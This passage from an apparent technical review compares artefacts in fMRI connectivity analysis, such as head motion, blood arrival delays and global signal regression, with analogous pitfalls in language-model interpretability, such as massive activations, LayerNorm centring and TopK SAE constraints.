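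These figures depend heavily on the SAE's design. When Gerasimov and colleagues allowed 80 active latents per token instead of 32, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. An older type of SAE, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active latents, had 81% stable latents at similar sparsity to their main setup but explained less variance (83% compared with 89%). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even sharper drop, from about 64% stable latents with 64 active per token to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also finds that statistics from a single SAE predict which latents will return, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers may therefore be able to flag doubtful latents without training dozens of SAEs.

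The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For the layer of Gemma 2 2B that they examined, the smaller SAEs soon reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but their latents were much slower to agree with it:

| Training tokens | Latents shared with the reference, TopK variant | Latents shared with the reference, ReLU |
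|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found the right latents. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions. One condition is that the best solution is unique, which is in doubt because overcomplete dictionaries are ambiguous. Their percentages may also be too high. In two of the three matched pairs they show as examples, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

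There is less evidence on whether latents recur across corpora, which matters more for a map made without a task. Comparing seeds tests only whether the algorithm gives repeatable results on one corpus. Paulo and Belrose saw seeds disagree on two datasets, but this doesn't show whether the latents of one dataset match those of the other. Ghosh and colleagues varied which activations they selected from a single corpus. When they chose activations that were as different from one another as possible, the SAEs reconstructed the original data less well, but automatic descriptions of their latents were more accurate in 79% of comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs agreed better across seeds when the training text came from the model itself. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model. If so, a model's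 own writing may give more repeatable components than general text, even though it covers fewer topics.

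## Shared signals that imitate networks: head motion, blood flow and massive activations

An artefact component is a real, repeatable pattern of joint variation that does not come from the function under study. In brain scans, the main sources are head movement and blood flow. In language models, a few units take enormous values at the same few tokens, which can make unrelated units look like a network.

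### How head movement changes correlations

Each voxel should record one piece of tissue, but it records parts of two if the head shifts by half a voxel's width, as *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations* explains. Movements of less than a millimetre are enough to affect correlations. Spisák, Jakab and colleagues (2014), in *Voxel-Wise Motion Artifacts*, add that rotating the head displaces some parts of the brain more than others. Neighbouring voxels therefore tend to be disturbed more similarly than distant ones.

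Suppose the true signals of two voxels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of c. Movement adds a disturbance of variance v to each, and the two disturbances have a correlation of q. The measured correlation is then

r = (c + qv)/(1 + v)

With c = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.60 for two neighbouring voxels with identical disturbances (q = 1) and 0.27 for two distant voxels with unrelated disturbances (q = 0).

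In *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012), Power and colleagues reported this distance effect in real scans. Movement lowered many long-distance correlations and raised many short-distance ones, even after the researchers realigned the images and subtracted the estimated effect of the movements. According to *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016), nobody examined the effect of movement on functional connectivity for the method's first 16 years, and then three teams published on it almost simultaneously.

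Movement can imitate a resting-state network, but it does not fully explain these networks. *Are Movement Artifacts in Magnetic Resonance Imaging a Real Problem?* describes isolated movement artefacts whose maps resembled the default mode network. *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations* cites an analysis of 1,000 people in which movement did not account for most of the correlations.

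### Group differences that movement put in doubt

Comparisons between groups are the most vulnerable to head motion, because some groups move more than others. Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012) sorted people into ten groups by how much they moved and mapped the differences in connectivity. In a passage quoted in *When remediating one artifact results in another*, they concluded that such maps could be mistaken for neuronal effects.

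Long-distance brain connections seemed to strengthen as children grew older, while short ones weakened. *Annual Research Review* calls this the most widely reproduced developmental result in fMRI connectivity, but part of it could come from head motion, because younger children tend to move more in the scanner. Power and colleagues changed their own earlier conclusions about brain development after correcting for movement.

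Studies of psychiatric and neurological conditions have the same problem. *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* attributes reports of weak long-distance connectivity in autism to the greater head movement of autistic participants. In its data from 7,270 adolescents, movement significantly affected the link between connectivity and 19 of 45 traits, even after standard cleaning. In *Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude*, differences between 12 people with schizophrenia and 14 healthy people disappeared under a strict limit on movement. That limit left only nine people in each group, though, so the study could have missed a real difference.

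Researchers disagree about how much of the association with movement is artefact. *Data quality influences observed links* (2017) found that people who move a lot differ from people who move little in much the same way that one person's restless days differ from their still days, so an artefact could pass for a lasting trait. In *Excessive data censoring in fMRI undermines individual precision and weakens brain-behavior associations*, Mejia, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used repeated scans of about 1,000 people to separate artefact from trait. They concluded that the standard check for movement bias overstates the artefact because it mostly detects stable differences between people. Some people who move a lot may really have different connectivity.

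### Blood that arrives at different times

The BOLD signal also contains slow waves that travel with the blood. Erdoğan, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression*, list changes in blood pressure, carbon dioxide and the vessel walls as possible sources. Researchers have recorded the same waves in tissue outside the brain, which is good evidence that neurons don't produce them. Many of the waves fall between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz, the range in which resting-state researchers look for networks, so filtering by frequency can't remove them without removing the networks' signals too.

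Blood reaches different voxels at different times. If two voxels contain only the same wave of frequency f, which reaches one of them τ seconds later, their correlation over a long recording is cos(2πfτ). For a wave that repeats every 20 seconds, a delay of 2 seconds gives a correlation of 0.81, a delay of 5 seconds gives 0, and a delay of 10 seconds gives −1. Voxels that receive blood at about the same time would therefore look like a network. The arteries on the two sides of the brain roughly mirror each other, so this false network could be symmetrical, like the motor cortex network.

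Erdoğan and colleagues estimated the wave from the whole brain's average signal, shifted it in time to fit each voxel, and then subtracted it. In nine people, this removed more variation than subtracting the average without a shift. Some of the improvement is automatic, because choosing the best shift for each voxel cannot make the fit worse.

### Sorting components into signal and noise

ICA often separates movement and blood flow into their own components, which researchers can then remove. Traditionally, someone identifies these by inspecting every component. A ring around the edge of the brain, with sudden jumps in the time course, suggests movement. A map that follows large blood vessels or fluid-filled spaces suggests a pulse, while slow fluctuations in grey matter suggest a network.

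A program called ICA-FIX automates this with a classifier trained on components that people have labelled. Comparing its decisions with human labels can measure how well it copies the labellers, but not whether they were right. For a more independent test, Mejia and colleagues checked how much movement noise remained after cleaning by also dropping the images around each movement. In people who moved more than average, dropping these images reduced the remaining noise by only 7% after ICA-FIX, compared with 18% after a conventional method that subtracts 36 measures of movement and other unwanted signals. ICA-FIX had apparently removed more of the noise already.

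Dropping images also discards useful data. Mejia and colleagues compared scans of 38 people with reference maps made from about 90 minutes of recording per person. For the people who moved more than average, the strictest rule discarded 34% of the data and increased the error of 30-minute ICA-FIX scans by about 30%. The reference maps may contain some movement artefact, which wouldn't show up as error in this comparison. Even so, the loss of data clearly outweighed the reduction in noise. Dropping tokens from a recording of a language model is much less of a problem, because the researcher can run the model on more text.

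### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In one example from Llama-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median size was 0.2. Only about four of some 40,000 values were massive, all in two units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

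Outlier dimensions are units with fairly large values at many tokens, whereas massive activations occur at very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted a unit as an outlier dimension if its values exceeded 6 at 6% or more of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers. They found 10 such units in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. Outlier dimensions mainly cause trouble for methods that favour high variance, such as PCA, and scaling every unit to the same variance largely solves this.

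Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks: they receive a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of their meaning. Each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. In the third layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the first token received 89% of the attention (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*).

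These values look very much like a network. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the affected units always become extreme together, in nearly fixed proportions. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies them in GPT-2 as units 138, 378 and 447. ICA would find such a group easily, because a signal that is constant except for one jump in 1,000 tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 995, more than three times that of the "after" component in ICA Lens.

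The group would also pass a test of stability across texts within one trained model, although which units belong to it depends largely on chance during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found the same three leading units in ten unrelated passages. But when they compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds, the leading three units had no overlap.

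### How massive activations form

Mao and colleagues give the most recent account of how a massive activation forms in a trained model. The models they studied use a gated MLP, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input h:

y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If one entry of h has a large value x, both copies grow in proportion to x, so their product grows as x². In the second layer of Llama-3.2-1B, input 894 averages about 8.8 at the first token. Its weights direct nearly all of the result into one column of W_down. That column feeds mainly into a few units, which reach values of about 400.

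Mao and colleagues found a similar controlling input in all six models they tested. When they changed only this input at the first token of Llama-3.2-1B, the massive activations disappeared and the token's share of attention fell from 89% to about 46%.

The first token is affected so reliably because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position. A layer near the end of the model cancels these activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In a map of MLP outputs, such as the one Liu, Gao and colleagues made, an early and a late layer could therefore appear strongly opposed because of one token.

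It is less clear why training produces these values. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that they protect the model during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so the gradients used to adjust the weights accumulate there. The model divides each vector by its overall size before the next computation, which makes the gradient smaller when the vector is larger. Consistent with this proposal, weakening the gradients in another way greatly reduced the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. McClendon and colleagues confirmed the relation between size and gradient, but found that it depends on the whole vector rather than on the largest unit.

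*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that massive activations make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, because they move the vector away from the points where neurons switch on or off. When the six largest activations in Pythia-160M were set to zero, the share of predictions that survived a small, deliberate disturbance fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Accuracy also halved, from 41% to 21%, so the lost robustness may partly reflect general damage to the model.

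Models can predict text equally well without such large values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and one with an extra normalisation step had a largest value of 520, compared with 3,818 without it. Its perplexity was slightly better, at 9.8 rather than 10.1. This suggests that the size of the values depends on the model's design rather than on language, though large values could still help with training or robustness.

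### How one token can link two unrelated units

Suppose a researcher records two unrelated units over 1,000 tokens. At 999 tokens their values have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation. At the remaining token, both have the value 100. Each unit's average is now 0.1, and the terms of the Pearson correlation are

Sum of products: 100² − 1,000 × 0.1² = 9,990
Sum of squares for each unit: 999 + 9,990 = 10,989

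The correlation is 9,990/10,989 ≈ 0.91. Other treatments of the same data give different results:

| Treatment | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Standardising each unit | 0.91 |
| Dropping the token | 0 |
| Using ranks instead of values | 0.003 |
| Scaling each token's vector to length 1, with 768 units | 0.27 |

Standardising makes no difference because Pearson correlation already removes each unit's average and spread. Ranking works because the value 100 becomes just the highest of 1,000 ranks.

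Liu and Han added a step to ICA Lens that divides each token's vector by its length, which weakens the influence of massive activations but doesn't eliminate it. With 768 units, an ordinary vector has a length of about 28, and the vector with the two large values has a length of about 144. Dividing by these lengths reduces the large values from 100 times the ordinary spread to about 19 times. In a layer with 4,096 units, the correlation would still be 0.63.

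Recording more texts wouldn't help either, because every text has a first token. Real models also have more extreme values than this example. In Llama-2-13B, the two massive activations at the first token average about −1,278 and −788. If the two units otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation over a text of 4,096 tokens would exceed 0.99.

### Token position and token frequency

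A shared signal can also be spread over many tokens. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector to each token according to its position, so two units may drift together from the beginning of a text to the end. Word frequency could have a similar effect.

Suppose two units have an average activation of 1 on common words and −1 on rare ones. Within each type of word, their activations are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If half the tokens are common words, each unit has a total variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Using rank correlation would barely change this, and dropping the common words would lose half the data. It is better to subtract each unit's average for each type of word, which reduces the correlation to 0.

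The same approach works for position. The researcher averages each unit's activation at each position over many texts and subtracts that average. This would also remove most of a massive activation. In Llama-2-13B, the largest one varies between texts with a standard deviation of only about 15. In Llama-2-7B the standard deviation is 141, which is far above ordinary activation values, so dropping the affected tokens would be safer there.

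Both corrections would help show whether the GPT-2 templates of Liu, Gao and colleagues reflect anything beyond position and frequent words. If a template disappears after the corrections, its units might still do something useful, since predicting words requires information about how common they are.

### Artefacts outside and inside the computation

Unlike scanner artefacts, which lie outside the brain's computation, massive activations are part of what the model computes, and removing them can break the model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no such effect.

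The damage varies widely between models. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many models. On encyclopedia text, Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity rose from 9 to more than 6,000, while Gemma-3-12B's rose only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear predictor of which models depend on these values.

Setting the massive activations to their average, instead of to zero, left accuracy in Llama-2-7B unchanged. The model depends on these values but hardly uses their variation from text to text, so they act like the bias terms b₁ and b₂ in an MLP. In a correlation map that includes the first token, these values appear as a difference between that token and all the others.

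Dropping the token from the activation matrix changes only the analysis, so the choice depends on the research question. Researchers looking for units that respond to the same content should drop it because it hides weaker relationships, but those studying how the model controls its attention should keep it, since the massive activations are what they are studying.

The same distinction applies to the hubs that Zheng and colleagues found in Qwen models. Exam accuracy collapsed when those units were set to zero, but zeroing massive activations can have the same effect, so the collapse doesn't show that the units process anything together. Fixing the hubs at their averages for each token position would be more informative. If accuracy then stayed the same, the model would need only those fixed values from them.

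## Anticorrelation: opposed networks, and opposition created by the analysis

Two networks are anticorrelated if one tends to be active when the other is quiet. Brain researchers reported an example in 2005, but in 2009 other researchers proved that one of the processing steps used to find it creates negative correlations in any data, even when no brain networks are opposed. The resulting dispute is relevant to language models because some of them perform a very similar step in every layer, and several tools for analysing them can create negative correlations in other ways.

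### The two networks of 2005

When a task demands attention, some brain regions routinely become more active and others less active. Fox, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks*, looked for the same division in resting scans. The regions that become more active during tasks were correlated with one another at rest, as were the regions that become less active, which largely make up the default mode network. The two sets were negatively correlated with each other. Fox and colleagues suggested that correlation brings together activity that serves the same goal, while anticorrelation keeps competing processes apart. Later papers often call the two sets "task-positive" and "task-negative".

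Before calculating the correlations, they had removed the global signal, which is the average over all voxels at each moment. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect much of the brain at once, so the global signal contains a good deal of noise. The usual way to remove it, global signal regression, fits the global signal g(t) to each voxel's signal Sᵢ(t) and keeps only the remainder xᵢ(t):

Sᵢ(t) = βᵢg(t) + xᵢ(t)

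### Why removing the average forces negative correlations

In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, worked out what this step does to a correlation map. Suppose there are N voxels, each with an average of zero over time. Then

g(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ(t)
βᵢ = Σₜ g(t)Sᵢ(t) / Σₜ g(t)²

The average of βᵢ over all voxels is exactly 1, because averaging Sᵢ in the numerator gives g and makes the numerator equal to the denominator. If we now add up the regression equation over all voxels, the left side is N g(t), and the fitted part on the right is also N g(t). The remainders must therefore cancel:

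Σᵢ xᵢ(t) = 0 at every moment

It follows that the covariances of any voxel i with all the voxels add up to zero:

Σⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Cov(xᵢ, Σⱼ xⱼ) = Cov(xᵢ, 0) = 0

This sum includes voxel i's covariance with itself, which is its variance, so its covariances with all the other voxels must add up to minus that variance. Any voxel that still varies has a negative covariance with at least one other voxel, even if all the voxels rose and fell together before the regression.

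Murphy and colleagues state the result for correlations, which is slightly too strong. For example, four voxels with the remainders u, u, u and −3u add up to zero, but the first voxel's correlations with the other three are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. Murphy and Fox (2017) state the result more carefully in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*. They say that the regression coefficients on a seed average exactly zero, but the correlations average only approximately zero.

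The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a brain made of k equally large networks. Suppose all voxels in a network carry the same signal, and the k signals are independent with the same variance σ². Every β is then 1, so the regression simply subtracts the average of the k signals. Each network's variance falls to σ²(1 − 1/k), and the covariance between any two networks falls from 0 to −σ²/k. The correlation between them becomes

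r = −(σ²/k) / [σ²(1 − 1/k)] = −1/(k − 1)

| Number of equal, independent networks | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 17 | 0 | −0.06 |

The last column would be the same if every pair of networks had started with a correlation of 0.6, because removing the average also removes the part they all share. Two networks that had nearly always agreed would become exact opposites.

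If the networks differ in size, the negative correlations are uneven. Suppose one network fills half the brain and two others fill a quarter each, and all three are independent with equal variance. After the regression, the large network correlates at −0.63 with each small one, while the small ones correlate at −0.20 with each other. A researcher could easily mistake this pattern for a specific opposition between the large network and the rest.

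Murphy and colleagues confirmed the basic result with simulated signals made of sine waves and noise. In all 1,000 simulations with two voxels, the correlation after the regression was exactly −1. With three voxels, the first voxel's correlations with the other two added up to −1.02 on average, close to the expected −1.

### Tests with breath-holding and rest

Murphy and colleagues also tested the regression on real scans in which they controlled the global signal. Eight adults watched a checkerboard that flashed for 20 seconds at a time. In most runs they also repeatedly held their breath for 20 seconds, which raises the BOLD signal across the whole brain. If the regression removed only the effect of breathing, a seed map of the visual cortex should have looked the same in every run. The visual cortex always had the strongest positive correlations, but the regions with negative correlations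 changed with the timing of the breath-holding. Positive correlations may therefore be more trustworthy than negative ones after the regression.

They then scanned 12 adults at rest and placed the seed in the posterior cingulate cortex, part of the default mode network. Without the regression, at most 0.59% of any person's voxels had clearly negative correlations with the seed, compared with an average of 5.1% with it. Before the regression, the seed's average correlation with the supposedly opposed areas ranged from −0.24 to 0.49 across people. Afterwards, it was about −0.42 in everyone.

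Murphy and colleagues concluded that the regression most likely caused the anticorrelations. They defined the opposed areas in each person as the voxels with a correlation below −0.35 after the regression, so the average had to be below −0.35 in every person. This makes the uniform value of −0.42 weaker evidence for their conclusion. The near absence of negative correlations before the regression doesn't depend on this selection.

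Time delays can also create false opposition. In another simulation, every voxel contained the same wave, delayed by up to an eighth of a cycle. After the regression, about half the voxels were negatively correlated with the seed. Delays of this size are realistic in the brain. Erdoğan and colleagues found that their time-shifted version of the regression produced weaker negative correlations in reference regions that should have none.

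### What the two sides came to agree on

Also in 2009, *The Global Signal and Observed Anticorrelated Resting State Brain Networks*, by Fox and others, confirmed the mathematical constraint but argued that it doesn't explain where the negative correlations occur, why they are consistent across people, or why some exist before the regression. The paper also found that the regression improved the match between correlations and brain anatomy.

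Murphy and Fox later agreed, in a 2017 paper they wrote together, that the regression guarantees some negative values but doesn't determine where they appear. They also agreed that it can create false anticorrelations in simulated data, and that false ones are hard to identify in real scans because there is no independent standard to compare them with.

Consistency across people is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the analysis could create similar anticorrelations in everyone. In the example with unequal networks, network size alone affects where the negative correlations occur, and people's networks are broadly similar in size. Murphy and Fox note that if the shift has a similar spatial pattern in everyone, a group analysis can find significant anticorrelations.

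Much of the disagreement is about what "opposed" should mean. After the regression, a negative correlation means that one network tends to be below the brain's average when the other is above it, though both could still be rising in absolute terms. Murphy and Fox compare the choice of whether to do the regression to studying a pond on a windy day. The motion that all the ripples share shows the direction of the wind, but it should be removed when looking for the spot where a pebble fell in.

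The global signal also partly reflects neural activity. Murphy and Fox cite recordings in monkeys in which neural activity at a single electrode correlated with the fMRI signal over nearly the entire cortex, and evidence that the global signal is weaker in more alert people. Removing it can therefore discard real brain activity, while keeping it leaves in some noise. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines* (2025) says global signal regression is still debated, partly because earlier work found that ICA-FIX alone left breathing-related fluctuations, which disappeared only after this regression.

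### Looking for opposition without the regression

Another way to test the 2005 finding is to remove noise without using the brain's average signal. In *Anticorrelations in resting state networks without global signal regression*, Chai, Nieto Castañón and colleagues (2012) scanned 15 people for ten minutes each. They extracted the main patterns of fluctuation from the white matter and the fluid-filled spaces, where neural activity should contribute little, and subtracted those patterns from every voxel. They placed the seed in the medial prefrontal cortex, another part of the default mode network.

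When three or more patterns were removed from each type of tissue, all six attention-related regions examined were negatively correlated with the seed, though less strongly than after global signal regression. The regression also produced a negative correlation between the seed and two visual areas that should be unrelated to it, but the alternative method did not. This is good evidence that the regression exaggerates the opposition but doesn't create all of it.

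When Chai and colleagues only filtered the signals by frequency and corrected for head movement, they found no negative correlations. Real opposition could still exist, because a shared signal can hide it. Suppose the signals of two networks each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.3. If an independent fluctuation with a variance of 0.5 is added to both, the measured correlation becomes (−0.3 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.13. However, the patterns from white matter and fluid may overlap with the global signal, and Murphy and Fox warn that methods that avoid the strict constraint can still be hard to interpret.

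Goelman, Gordon and Bonne (2014), in *Maximizing Negative Correlations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI by Time-Lag*, compared the significant connections found with and without global signal regression in the same 18 people. The positive connections overlapped by 75% to 86%, depending on whether the images had been smoothed, but the negative ones overlapped by only 16% to 30%. When one signal was shifted in time, positive connections tended to weaken and negative connections tended to strengthen. They suggest that blood flow and blood volume respond differently in different regions, which could make a real connection appear delayed and negative.

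Even in their analysis without the regression, though, they centred the correlations by subtracting the average from every connection before testing it. Some of the "negative" connections may therefore have been only less positive than most.

#### Electrodes in the brain

Electrode recordings avoid the complications of blood flow. *Electrophysiological dynamics of antagonistic brain networks reflect attentional fluctuations* (Kucyi, Daitch and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from 31 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They watched a series of scenes and pressed a button for cities but not for mountains. When a mountain appeared, activity rose in the dorsal attention network, which directs attention to the outside world, before it fell in the default mode network.

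At rest, most pairs of electrodes in these two networks showed no simultaneous opposition. Kucyi and colleagues then shifted the signals by up to two seconds in either direction and took the most negative correlation. This delayed opposition was stronger during the task than at rest. In six people with electrodes in the right places, it was also stronger in runs with better attention.

Searching many delays for the most negative value will find some opposition even in noise. The comparison between task and rest is sounder, because the same search applies to both. Kucyi and colleagues suggest that when one network rises and the other falls soon after, the slow blood response might make the two changes look simultaneous in fMRI. They also describe an earlier electrode study by Keller and colleagues, which found simultaneous opposition in some pairs of regions, but weaker than in fMRI.

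#### Changes with consciousness

Demertzi and colleagues argue that the anticorrelations reflect neural activity because they change with a person's state. They are weaker after a night without sleep and absent in unresponsive patients with brain damage, and they return when people recover. But these changes could have another explanation, because alertness is also linked to the global signal. If that signal grows as people become less alert, it could hide opposition that is still there.

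An animal study that Murphy and Fox cite makes this explanation less likely. In awake rats, two regions involved in emotion were anticorrelated with or without global signal regression. In anaesthetised rats, they were not anticorrelated even after the regression, which should have revealed any anticorrelation masked by a shared signal.

Demertzi and colleagues propose that inhibition within each region indirectly allows opposed activity to develop between the two networks. They don't think that one network directly inhibits the other, because most long-distance connections in the brain are excitatory. Their proposal is still a hypothesis, but it gives a reason not to interpret a negative correlation as suppression.

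#### Two studies from 2026

In *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* (2026), Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues simulated 34 regions of the mouse cortex. Each region had an excitatory and an inhibitory group of neurons, but only excitatory connections ran between regions. They fitted the simulation to mouse scans without global signal regression, then applied the regression to both the simulated and the scan data. The two sets of correlations matched moderately well (0.57), and in both, parts of the default mode network were opposed to a sensory region. Opposition can therefore arise even if no region directly inhibits another.

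Fasoli and colleagues see the match as a separate success because they hadn't fitted the simulation to the regressed data. It is less independent than this suggests. The covariances after the regression depend entirely on the covariances before it:

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Cov(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) − Cov(Sᵢ, g)Cov(Sⱼ, g)/Var(g)

A simulation that reproduces the original covariances will automatically reproduce the regressed ones. The original correlations matched about equally well (0.55).

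*Retinotopic coding organizes the interaction between internally and externally oriented brain networks* (Steel, Angeli and Robertson, 2026) looked at smaller groups of voxels in long, high-resolution scans of seven people, without using global signal regression. After accounting for the brain's other networks, the default and dorsal attention networks had an average correlation of 0.03, not significantly different from zero.

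Some voxels in the default network respond to images at a particular place in a person's field of view. Those whose activity falls in response had a correlation of −0.21 with the attention network, and those whose activity rises had a correlation of 0.28. The opposed voxels make up only about 5% of the default network. These values are imprecise because they come from seven people, but they suggest that part of one network can oppose the other while another part rises and falls with it, so asking whether the two whole networks are opposed may be too coarse.

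### When the sign of a unit is arbitrary

In a brain scan, a rise in the BOLD signal means the same thing in every voxel, but the sign of a unit's activation in a language model often has no fixed meaning. In the gated MLP of a Llama model, for example, the activation of neuron i is the product of two numbers, one computed from row i of W_gate and the other from row i of W_up. Reversing the signs of row i of W_up and column i of W_down would flip the sign of the neuron's activation at every token but leave the MLP's output unchanged.

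In models that use RMSNorm, a normalisation step described below, the signs of the residual stream's coordinates are also arbitrary. Reversing a coordinate everywhere the model writes to it or reads from it would change no predictions, but it would flip the sign of every correlation between that coordinate and the others. A negative correlation between two of these coordinates is therefore no evidence of opposition.

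Suppose a researcher finds the 2005 pattern in a Llama model, with positive correlations within each of two groups and negative correlations between them. Reversing the sign of every unit in one group would make all the correlations positive, so the researcher could equally well describe the two groups as a single network. But if three groups are all negatively correlated with one another, reversing a group changes the sign of two of the three correlations between groups, so at least one remains negative whichever groups are reversed.

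The MLP neurons of GPT-2 do have a meaningful sign, because their nonlinear function σ passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones. SAE latents usually have one too, since they are either zero or positive. For these units it makes sense to ask whether a negative correlation reflects opposition. The results below are derived from the definitions of each step and illustrated with invented numbers, so they show which effects the steps can produce but not how strong those effects are in a trained model.

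### Subtracting the mean over tokens or over units

One way to centre an activation matrix is to subtract each unit's average over all tokens, which is the first step of ICA. This leaves every correlation between units unchanged.

Subtracting the average over all units at each token is the equivalent of removing the global signal. Some models do this themselves. Before each attention or MLP block, GPT-2 and Pythia apply LayerNorm, which rescales the token's vector x:

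LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + b

Here μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the entries of x, and the vectors γ and b hold learned constants. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm instead, which divides by the typical size of the entries without subtracting their average:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/√(mean of xᵢ²)

In LayerNorm, the entries of (x − μ)/s add up to zero at every token, so their covariances have the same constraint as those of voxels after global signal regression. Multiplying by γ changes the weight of each unit in that sum but doesn't remove the constraint. RMSNorm doesn't impose this constraint.

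For single units the effect is usually negligible. GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and if they were independent with equal variance, LayerNorm would give each pair a correlation of about −1/767, or −0.0013. It can be much larger if a few big groups carry most of the variation. Take the four-unit layer from earlier, in which units 1 and 2 copy the French signal a, and units 3 and 4 copy the cooking signal b. In the balanced collection of text, the two pairs are uncorrelated. The average over the four units is (a + b)/2, and subtracting it leaves

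Units 1 and 2: (a − b)/2
Units 3 and 4: (b − a)/2

The correlation between the pairs is now −1. The subtraction alone causes this, since the text here is balanced. Opposition can also come from the text, as in the collection of English recipes and French news.

Whether this affects a recording depends on where in the model the researcher takes it. LayerNorm changes the copy of the residual stream that a block takes as input, but not the stream itself. The constraint therefore applies to block inputs and to the model's final vector after its last LayerNorm, but not automatically to the MLP outputs that Liu, Gao and colleagues recorded in GPT-2. Some interpretability software also adjusts the weights so that the residual stream averages zero at every token. This doesn't affect GPT-2's predictions, because LayerNorm would remove the average anyway, but it can change the correlations.

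#### Global signal regression with massive activations

A researcher might also borrow global signal regression from brain imaging to remove signals that all units share. This would work badly in a model with massive activations. Suppose one of N units has an enormous value at the first token, while the other units have ordinary values there. The global signal is then close to zero except at that token. The other units hardly vary with it, so their β values are near zero. But the average of all β values must be 1, so the massive unit has a β close to N.

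At every token after the first, the regression subtracts about N g(t) from the massive unit. Since N g(t) is the sum of all the units, this leaves roughly minus the sum of the others. If many of those units rise and fall together, the massive unit will appear anticorrelated with them. Dropping the first token before the regression avoids this.

### A fixed number of active latents

A TopK SAE allows only K latents to be active at each token. Let zᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and 0 otherwise. If exactly K latents are active at every token, the zᵢ always add up to K. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so each latent's covariances with all the latents, including itself, again add up to zero. For m equally common latents, the average correlation between two of them is −1/(m − 1), whatever the value of K. With 16,384 latents this is about −0.00006, far too small to matter for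 any one pair.

The effect is much larger for groups of latents. If a researcher divides the latents into two groups and counts how many in each are active at every token, the two counts always add up to K. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount, so their correlation is −1, even if the groups are random. With three random groups of equal size, each pair of counts would have a correlation of about −0.5. If Li and colleagues had used a TopK SAE and counted the active latents in each of their two lobes at every token, the lobes would have seemed perfectly opposed.

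The constraint is weaker in practice if a TopK SAE includes a ReLU step, because fewer than K latents may then be active. It also applies only to which latents are active, so the strengths of two active latents can still rise together.

Sparse activity also makes real opposition hard to detect. If two latents are each active on a share p of tokens and never on the same token, their correlation is −p/(1 − p). The stable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. Two latents that were each active at that rate but never together would have a correlation of only −0.0044, which any ordinary threshold would discard.

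Counting the tokens on which both latents are active is more sensitive. In a million tokens, two independent latents of this kind would be active together about 19 times, so a count of zero would be clear evidence that they occur together less often than chance predicts, though it wouldn't show why.

### When a specific latent replaces a general one

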